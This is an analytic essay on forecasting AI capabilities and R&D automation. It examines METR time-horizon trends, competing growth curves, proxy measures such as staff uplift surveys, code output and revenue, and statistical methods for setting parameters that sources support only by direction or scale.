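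On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates current public models and describes them as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Using estimated lengths extends the scale, but makes the measurement depend partly on judgement. Scoring open-ended tasks also requires judgement, because a person has to decide whether the answer is good.

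This update produced high readings. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR (2026) concluded that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one contest, in which the AI speeds up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic reported in a questionnaire and an interview. A modeller can take a working week as the right scale for the horizon in late 2026, but 40 hours is not a measured value.

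Time horizon is an uneven unit at shorter task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing the straight line in the logistic formula with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. An AI therefore moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new fit was better than a standard logistic fit at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two fits nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the finding barely changes current horizon estimates.

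Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. METR's chart may thus be a good record of rising ability even where human minutes are a poor unit. That is enough for a scenario model that needs only a trend, but a threshold such as "one year of human work" requires human time to be a reliable unit at that length. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

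The pace is also more robust than the level in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a contributor to the forum LessWrong. The reanalysis allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this bias remains untested.

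When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged suite in January, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the new release is not an independent replication. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 of the older release's 170 tasks in the new one.

### Which curve to extend

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis. METR's original analysis found a straight line from 2019 to early 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. Since then, one group has argued that the line bends upward and another that it is about to flatten.

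Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked the predictions against the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines described progress best, with one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several continuously accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

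The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which an AI gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused training on such conditions, whereas the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on them. Anyone who uses the faster pace in a model of the whole economy is assuming that it also applies to other kinds of work.

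None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so its test can't rule out a coming plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. Growth on this curve is fastest on 6 June 2025 and then slows. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

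That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised the error in its logarithm. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10 percent adds far more to the squared error than missing GPT-4's 4-minute horizon entirely, so the last few models largely determine the fit. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. METR objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

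Later readings are strong evidence against this sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling when it is growing fastest. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near GPT-5 has a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. The November reading of a working week is about nine times the ceiling.

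Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. But the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November, which doesn't fit this model either. Their broader argument that the exponential forecast was fragile still holds, because past data can't rule out a plateau that hasn't begun.

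The slow exponential has also done badly. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 pace implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, and two months later called these numbers much too conservative. The November reading is around twice what the old pace implied. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because the task set is new and the task lengths are partly estimated, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of acceleration.

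For a model built now, an exponential at the recent pace is a reasonable central case, with a faster curve and a later plateau as separate structural assumptions. The uncertainty bands also need a label specifying what they cover. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, extends METR's trend to tasks of a week, a month and a year, excluding AI models with horizons above 16 hours. It calculates its bands by resampling the AI models 10,000 times, and warns that they show variation between AI models but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. The bands also don't cover the possibility that the trend isn't exponential.

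### The horizon that counts as an Automated Coder

Forecasting a date from a trend requires a threshold. In the AI Futures Model, the threshold is the 80 percent horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder. Nobody has observed such an AI, so each modeller chooses a number, much as SaferAI's experts judge what a benchmark score means for misuse.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his median requirement from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but several inputs changed at once, so that shift does not isolate the effect of the lower requirement.

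Suppose the 80 percent horizon is now 8 hours, a fifth of a working week, as the ratio in the GPT-5 example would suggest. A working year is 2,000 hours, which is 250 times as long, or eight doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach one working year in 29 months and three working years in 34 months. Lowering the requirement from three working years to one therefore brings the date forward by less than six months, though by more if growth slows on the way and by less if it accelerates.

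Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in more than one way. Its horizon joined the data behind the trend, the continued fast pace of new models helped to shorten the doubling time, and the model's impressiveness lowered the threshold. All of these changes bring the date closer. If Kokotajlo was impressed by how useful the model was in practice, the lower threshold reflects something the benchmark missed, but if he was impressed by the benchmark result, the forecast counts one measurement twice. The register entry should record what impressed him.

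Whether a requirement of one year is too high or too low depends on what long tasks are like. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job, but routinely split a month-long project among several workers. If all long projects could be divided this way, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. The requirement would then be 25 times too high. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. On the other hand, METR's tasks are tidier than an engineer's job, which is a reason to require a longer horizon on the test than the work itself would demand.

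### From benchmark success to useful work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and disagreement about what counts as done. In 2025, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

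The gap was still there in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. METR had models design new evaluations for AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

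The writer Ramez Naam gives a larger estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared the 80 percent horizons that OpenAI and Google report for AI use inside their companies with the horizons that an extrapolation of METR's chart implies for the same models. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which predicts horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them, and the two companies may define a task or a success differently from METR. The ratios support the direction of a correction, and perhaps its size.

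Some evidence suggests that measured time horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months, when the measured horizon was 12 hours. Those projects had unusually precise specifications. The gap between measured and actual performance seems to depend on how precisely the task is specified, so a single discount for all work would be too large for precisely specified tasks and too small for vague ones.

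One way to correct for the gap is to turn it into a delay. If useful work lags the benchmark by a factor of 33 and horizons double every 3.6 months, work reaches a given length about 18 months after the benchmark does. This assumes the ratio stays constant, but Naam reports that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. If the ratio keeps rising, so does the delay, and the model needs a separate doubling time for real work. A modeller who has already set a high threshold because benchmarks overstate AI's abilities should not also add a delay, since that would correct for the same gap twice.

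Modellers can also take the rate of change from one source and the starting level from another. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model of office work can use METR's chart to estimate the rate of change and tests of office work to set the starting level. The time tasks take people may not be the best scale for those tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on an ordinary computer, found that agents had serious difficulty with 76 percent of the tasks that take people over 2 hours, but also with 44 percent of those that take under 30 minutes, often because of what the agent had to see and click.

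The third way is to measure the effect directly, without using a threshold. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants spent eight hours making a script for training a language model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This measured speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6. The uplift over working without AI is 1.8 times whatever Opus 4.6 already provided, so it would be 2.7 if Opus 4.6 provided an uplift of 1.5, and 5.4 if it provided 3. The result could also be checked by timing the script, and AI does best on tasks that can be checked this way.

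Models of AI research need this last link most. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) models it as a separate stage, in which a higher ECI yields more research labour. He treats the step from labour to faster progress separately because experiments also need computing power. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he concluded that a moderate rise in the ECI had recently produced a large rise in labour. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up should instead conclude that research effort has become more productive. The same acceleration is compatible with different values for the two links, so a modeller who uses it to set one link has to state the value of the other.

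## Using proxy series when the quantity itself is not measured

Few parameters have a direct measurement like the speed-up in METR's pilot study. For most of the others, a modeller has to work back from a proxy, and it helps to write down how the two are related:

observed = quantity × coverage × bias + noise

Coverage is the fraction of the quantity that the measurement reaches. Bias is the factor by which the measurement overstates or understates the part it reaches, and noise is random error. Suppose workers complete 1,000 tasks an hour with AI and use Claude for 30 percent of them. If Anthropic's logs miss a tenth of those, they will contain about 270 tasks. Dividing 270 by the coverage (0.3) and the bias (0.9) recovers the 1,000, but only if the modeller knows both factors.

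A proxy may cover different people, tasks or dates from the parameter it stands in for, it may overstate or understate the parameter, and its coverage and bias may change over time. A modeller needs estimates of coverage and bias to set a starting level, but needs only to know that they stay constant to estimate a growth rate.

### Three starting values for mid-2026

Korinek and colleagues use proxies to set the share of tasks that AI affects, its diffusion across those tasks and the gain per use. The data only partly determine each parameter, so they also apply a discount or make a choice to set its value.

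For affected tasks, the data are the shares of working time that occupations spend on tasks with significant Claude use. These average 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in all others, or 0.14 overall when weighted by employment (0.624 × 0.22 + 0.376 × 0.01). The scoring rules discount use in which Claude only assists by half and exclude tasks with little use. If all the counted use were assistive, giving it full weight would double the figure to 0.28, so the half-weight rule alone could leave out anything from none to half of the true level.

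The figure is also too low because it covers only Claude, but dividing it by Claude's market share would overcorrect. A task counts once its Claude use is significant, so including people who do the same task with another assistant would not raise the figure. The figure misses only the tasks that people do mainly with other assistants.

A wrong starting level also distorts growth here, because the modellers choose the 2030 values separately. In the substantial scenario, the affected share rises from 0.14 to 0.30. If the true share in 2026 were 0.28, it would barely rise in that scenario and would fall in the modest one, which ends at 0.20.

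The diffusion figure of 0.10 depends much more on the modellers' discount. It is below the Census Bureau survey's 18 and 32 percent, and below the 23 percent of firms whose workers used generative AI in their own tasks in late 2025. If the firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers and nobody else uses it, Korinek and colleagues' figure implies that workers in those firms use AI on 31 percent of the relevant occasions. A survey of workers could test that percentage.

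Their reason for the discount is that adopters use AI on few tasks. This justifies a discount only if adopters use AI on few of the tasks that AI affects, because diffusion applies only to those tasks and the 0.14 has already excluded the rest. Otherwise the model makes the same correction twice. The dates introduce an error in the opposite direction, since the surveys are about half a year older than the anchor. The model always multiplies affected tasks by diffusion, so a single measurement of the share of all work done with AI could replace both numbers.

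The gain per use starts at 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45, depending on the scenario. These are natural logarithms, so a worker using AI produces between 1.35 and 1.57 times as much per hour. The modellers chose the values from the range that field trials and studies of leading firms suggest. They note that these gains are about a quarter of the 1.6 that another study estimated from conversations with Claude. That estimate implies that tasks take about a fifth of the usual time, since e to the power 1.6 is about 5.

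The quarter is a comparison between two kinds of evidence, and the modellers did not get their values by multiplying 1.6 by a fraction. Anthropic presents the conversation study as a complement to laboratory studies in narrow domains, and conversations do cover many more kinds of work than a trial can. But people chose which tasks to give to Claude, and the conversations don't record the time they later spend checking or repairing the result. A trial that assigns the tasks and times them to completion avoids both problems. These are good reasons to go well below 1.6, but they don't support a quarter over other fractions. The extreme scenario's 0.80 for 2030 is half the conversation estimate.

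### Level bias and growth bias

When noise is small, dividing a later proxy reading by an earlier one gives the growth factor of the quantity, multiplied by any change in coverage and any change in bias. Coverage and bias cancel if they stay constant. For example, if logs always capture 27 percent of AI-assisted tasks, the number of logged tasks grows at the same rate as the total.

If Claude's share of AI use rises from 30 to 45 percent in a year, the use recorded in Claude's logs will grow by half even when total use stays the same. The same change in share distorts the estimate less when total use is growing fast. If total use grows tenfold in that year, the logs will show fifteenfold growth, and the apparent doubling time will be 3.1 months instead of 3.6.

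Surveys of Anthropic's staff are a harder case. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use two of them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to estimate how fast coding uplift is growing. Employees put uplift at 1.25 in the first survey and, seven months later, at 4. The modellers track uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. This rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

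Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth rate still holds unless the overestimate has increased significantly. Whether they are right depends on which quantity the error multiplies.

| Error in the survey answers | True uplift at first | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time of uplift − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 4 | 2.0 months |
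| Staff double the part that AI adds, both times | 1.125 | 2.5 | 2.0 months |
| Staff overstate uplift itself by a factor of 1.2, both times | 1.04 | 3.33 | 1.2 months |
| Staff are right at first, then double the part that AI adds | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.7 months |

A constant multiplicative error in uplift minus 1 does not change the doubling time, but one in uplift itself does, because subtracting 1 from the first reading of 1.25 leaves only 0.25. If the surveys overstated uplift by a factor of 1.25, the first would mean that AI gave no help, and the growth rate would be undefined. Errors of that size do occur. METR (2026) notes that developers in its early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. An error that large would hardly matter for a reading of 4, but it is bigger than the whole 25 percent gain in the first survey.

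The two surveys also asked different people. The first figure is a median for staff selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second is a geometric mean from what METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll. Heavy users tend to report larger gains, so a first survey of ordinary staff would probably have given a lower figure, making growth look even faster.

The modellers themselves first lengthen the doubling time from 2 months to 3.5, because the AI in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. They want to know how uplift grows with capability, so they count the time until the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level. At 3.5 months each, the 3.6 doublings would take about 12.5 months instead of 7. Kokotajlo then sets his median at 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt,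 a researcher at Redwood Research, who both have the sense that uplift doubles more slowly. An assumptions register should list the two changes in separate rows, because the 3.5 comes from a second measured series and the move to 5 is judgement.

The first correction assumes that Mythos Preview was a temporary jump above a stable trend. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. If the faster pace lasts, a forecast in calendar months should use a doubling time nearer to the uncorrected 2. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.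 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again extrapolated self-reported uplift in November and warned that the reports may be too optimistic.

METR's own survey of 349 technical workers suggests much slower growth. The median respondent put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Uplift minus 1 therefore doubled in about 7 months over the first year, and the forecast implies that the next doubling will take about 20 months. The 2025 figure relies on memory, and the survey covers academics and founders as well as engineers. But the same people answered the same question for every date, so the trend is not affected by changes in who responded, as the Anthropic figures are.

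### Speed, value and lines of code

These surveys' results differ partly because their questions differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it unclear what Anthropic's fourfold uplift means. On one reading, the company would do equally well without the AI if its technical staff worked four times as many hours as they do now.

Respondents may have meant something weaker, such as finishing their current tasks in a quarter of the time. In METR's survey, the median reported speed-up was 3, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken much longer by hand, so it raises the reported speed-up, but it may add little to the project. A model of research progress needs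 the value figure, which a survey about speed will usually overstate.

Lines of code are a more objective proxy, but they are further from the quantity being estimated. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard production function gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

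This estimate barely depends on how well code can replace other research work. Uplift is 2.75 if code is a poor replacement and 2.91 if it is a good one. In the first case, researchers will move time from coding to other research, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. In the second, they will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about 5 is enough to produce that much code.

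Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI help does not increase. Using a formula from Greenblatt, Kwa converts a researcher uplift of 2.83 into 1.77 for research and development (R&D) as a whole. The same observation therefore supports an uplift of 8 for code, 2.83 for a researcher's output and 1.77 for the pace of R&D. A modeller who uses 8 for the pace of R&D will overstate the effect of AI more than fourfold.

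The main bias in the code figure is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift to about 2. His central estimate is 2.5, although he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

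Wordy code is less of a problem for estimating growth. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, so Kwa argues that wordiness explains little of the later rise. Going from 2.5 to 8 in two quarters is a doubling every 3.6 months, and a constant wordiness factor would not change that rate. The factor would matter if a modeller converted the figures into researcher uplift and subtracted 1. The result doubles every 3.6 months with the raw figures, but every 2.2 months if both are first divided by 1.83.

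### Revenue as a proxy for capability

The AI Futures Project, which develops the AI Futures Model, also uses the leading AI developer's revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, because customers' payments don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or about 17 percent per point. The modellers extend this curve and guess what the leading company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder.

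Revenue also rises for reasons unrelated to capability. A company can devote more of its computing power to customers and less to research, or change its profit margin on each query. The AI Futures Project says its curve omits both factors and that the relation may not be exponential even without them. It adjusts for them by judgement. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the modellers expect this to slow soon and use a rate of five to seven times a year. Since they put the ECI's rise at about 15 points a year, they are assuming that the next 15 points will multiply revenue by less than the last 15 did.

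Accounting rules affect coverage. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all customer payments for its models through cloud partners such as Amazon as its own revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20 percent of such sales. A company that sells $50 million directly and $50 million through partners would report $100 million under Anthropic's rule and $60 million under OpenAI's old one. On the fitted curve, that difference corresponds to 3.3 ECI points, or nearly three months of progress. A series that follows the leading company would make such a jump if the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, even if the models had not changed.

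Figures for the whole market differ far more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates for 2025, all of which the trade press calls "the AI market". The lowest, $37 billion, is spending on generative AI by US businesses. The highest, $1.478 trillion, is a forecast of all AI spending worldwide. All four are correct for their own scope, but a modeller who takes one year's figure from one source and the next year's from another could get almost any growth rate.

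Revenue and capability can also diverge for a while. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below an earlier projection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still held the ECI record until November. Lower prices or stronger competition could have caused the shortfall without making the models weaker.

### Borrowed distributions

When no series exists, a modeller can borrow a whole probability distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, illustrates this with a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods. Such robots have no long record of failures, so the modeller can start from known picking times for ordinary automated equipment and add a small probability, ε, that the AI fails badly. If it does, the delay is drawn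 from a second distribution in which extreme values are much more common.

Alternatively, the modeller can assume that the AI behaves exactly like the process it replaces, and refit the distribution as data come in. After each refit, a goodness-of-fit test shows whether the assumed shape still matches the data.

Perrier leaves ε to expert judgement, and the result can depend heavily on its value. Suppose an ordinary pick takes 1 minute and a bad failure takes 100. If ε is 0.1 percent, the average pick takes 1.1 minutes, and if ε is 1 percent, it takes 2. Early data won't be enough to determine ε, because 300 picks without a bad failure are still compatible with a value of 1 percent. The goodness-of-fit test can't help either, since ordinary picks may match the borrowed distribution perfectly before any of the rare failures has happened. The borrowed data therefore support only the typical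 case, so the extremes, which are usually what matters in a model of risk, depend on judgement.

A proxy estimate can be improved by fitting it to a population closer to the one being modelled. Korinek and colleagues get a search discount for displaced workers of 0.17 when they fit it to all job-seekers of 2010–19. But unemployed sales and office workers took jobs outside the cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, while unemployed managers and professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Fitting the discount to managers and professionals gives about 0.09. If AI mostly displaces such workers, past data alone support a value close to the substantial scenario's 0.08. The extreme scenario's 0.04 is lower than anything in those data.

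### Which measures to collect

Better proxies for the automation of AI research would have to come largely from the companies doing it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI takes over in practice. No single measure tracks this perfectly, they argue, so they recommend collecting several with different weaknesses. Companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power between uses, and how much of their research spending goes to capital instead of staff. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work, and running randomised comparisons of people and AI would take even more. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report some of it to governments in confidence, and it could perhaps be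 published as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

Time records would be especially useful to modellers because they would help show how well code replaces other research work. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. On that assumption, they would now spend about 17 percent of their time coding if code is a poor replacement for other work, and 83 percent if it is a good one. Even a rough record would distinguish between these cases and show whether the initial assumption was right.

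METR recommends that staff surveys ask about value instead of speed, define it carefully, and be given to managers or to people who study productivity inside the company. It also recommends adequate samples, whereas Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

Measures that a company collects but doesn't publish are of limited use to outsiders. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other modellers can adopt METR's conclusion but can't work out the coverage or bias of the data behind it.

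### Signs that a proxy has failed

A sudden jump on the date a definition changed is the easiest sign to spot. Gradual changes in what a definition captures are harder to see. Anthropic's figure for code per contributor divides by the number of people who have written any code in the past twelve months. If occasional contributors stop coding, the average will rise although nobody is writing more, and if sales staff start coding, it will probably fall. Kwa doubts that this has had much effect, but only Anthropic can check. When a definition changes, the modeller needs at least one period measured under both definitions, so that the ratio between the two measurements can link the old series to the new one.

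Selection shows up as a low or falling response rate, or as answers that vary with who was asked. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took its survey. Experiments can have the same problem. In a later METR uplift trial, developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, which would make the measured effect too small. If the mix of participants changes between two readings, the series can rise or fall even if every group stays the same, so a modeller should compare growth within groups before trusting the total.

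People may also change their answers or behaviour because they are being measured. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier findings and lowered their answers, perhaps making them more accurate. If that knowledge spreads, average answers could fall even as AI becomes more useful. Counting lines of code creates the opposite risk, because a company that celebrates the count gives its staff a reason to produce more lines.

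Comparing a proxy with something closer to the final result can show whether the two have diverged. METR looked at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of its value questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. On a larger scale, AI Forecast Ledger relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gain. Once a proxy diverges from the result it stands for, the modeller should fit the growth rate only to the period when they moved together, and treat later proxy readings as evidence of direction at most.

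## Setting values when a source supports only direction or scale

Many rows in an assumptions register give only an inequality or a rough size, but a model needs a number or a distribution to run. The modeller has to choose one, and that choice can change the result by years or by tens of percentage points.

### What each kind of support allows

Let θ be the parameter and θ₀ a reference value, such as a measurement from an earlier period. Evidence of direction supports only an inequality, either θ > θ₀ or θ < θ₀. A bound is also an inequality, but it gives a value that θ itself can't pass, whereas θ₀ usually measures something else. Evidence of scale places θ between θ₀/k and kθ₀ for some factor k.

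| Support | Statement | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | θ < θ₀ | Displaced workers switch occupations less easily than job-seekers did in 2010–19 | How far θ is below θ₀ |
| Bound | θ ≤ b | The share of occasions on which people use AI is no higher than the share of workers whose firms use it | Where θ lies below b |
| Scale | θ₀/k ≤ θ ≤ kθ₀ | AI could affect some tens of percent of all tasks by 2030 | The value within the range, and often k |

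The register should state k, because "the right order of magnitude" is ambiguous. Some people mean a range whose top is ten times its bottom, so k is about 3.2. Others mean a factor of ten either way, so k is 10 and the top is a hundred times the bottom.

When a source gives only one bound on a parameter, the parameter's definition sometimes provides the other. For example, a share can't fall below 0, so an upper bound on it leaves a finite range. A lower bound on uplift leaves every higher value possible, because uplift has no maximum.

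### Encoding the statement in a model

A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, while a log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios. If θ lies between 0.1 and 10, a uniform distribution puts 91 percent of the probability above 1, while a log-uniform distribution puts 50 percent there. A log-uniform distribution usually suits evidence of scale better, because that evidence is about ratios. But it can't extend down to zero, so the modeller has to invent a lower bound for any parameter that has only an upper bound.

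A lognormal distribution favours the middle of the range and allows some probability outside it. To put 90 percent of the probability within a factor k of the median, the modeller sets the standard deviation of ln θ to

σ = ln k / 1.645

because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. For k = 3, σ is 0.67, and for k = 10 it is 1.40. The mean of a lognormal is exp(σ²/2) times its median, which is 1.25 times for k = 3 and 2.7 times for k = 10. In a model that multiplies its factors and reports expected damage, widening one factor's range from 3 to 10 therefore doubles the answer, even though the central estimate hasn't moved.

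Sources seldom give the probability that their range should contain. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported that METR put Anthropic's pace of AI progress at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The geometric middle of that range is 1.97, and each end is a factor of k = 1.52 away from it. METR's wording could mean that the range holds 90 percent of the probability or only half. The chance of a pace above 4 times is about 0.3 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

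When a source supports only a direction, the modeller can truncate a distribution at θ₀, deleting the part on the wrong side and rescaling the rest. For example, if a lognormal has a median of 0.17 and 90 percent of its probability within a factor of 4 of that median, deleting everything above 0.17 lowers the median to 0.096. Only the 0.17 and the direction come from the evidence. The size of the drop depends on the factor of 4, which the modeller chose. If the direction itself is in doubt, a mixture reflects that doubt better than truncation, for example with 90 percent of the probability below θ₀ and 10 percent above.

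The modeller can also avoid assigning probabilities by running the model on a grid of values, usually spaced by equal ratios. The number of runs grows quickly with each added parameter, and eight parameters with three values each need 6,561. A computer can manage that many, but the full results are too much for a reader to take in. The share of runs in which an outcome occurs is its probability only if every grid point is equally likely, an assumption the modeller used the grid to avoid.

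### Keeping the whole set of values

The econometrician Charles Manski has developed partial identification, the theory of doing without a distribution, since the late 1980s. The researcher first finds every value that fits the data with no further assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and shows how far each one narrows the set. Manski works in this order because, he argues, conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

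Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 workers, 800 reply, and 400 of those use AI. Depending on the 200 who didn't reply, the true share is anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave the same range. If the researcher assumes that people who didn't reply are at least as likely to use AI as those who did, the range shrinks to 50 to 60 percent. This assumption about direction halves the range, and a reader who rejects it can use the wider one.

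The same approach works for a model's output. In the economic model of Korinek and colleagues, diffusion in mid-2026 has only an upper bound, the 32 percent of workers whose firms use AI. With the substantial scenario's other values for that date, AI raises productivity by at most 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.32 × 0.35, or 0.9 percent. The modellers' choice of 0.10 for diffusion gives 0.3 percent. Given those other values, the bound alone is enough to rule out a gain of several percent by mid-2026.

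Output ranges become very wide when several parameters have only bounds. Their extremes then come from setting every parameter to its worst value at once, a combination hardly anyone would consider likely.

### Sign restrictions and the influence of the prior

Macroeconomists have long used assumptions about the direction of an effect to narrow down possible explanations of their data. They often use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several series, such as interest rates, prices and output, from their past values. The data show how the prediction errors move together, but many combinations of causes could produce the same pattern. One remedy is to impose sign restrictions, such as keeping only the combinations in which an unexpected rise in interest rates does not raise prices.

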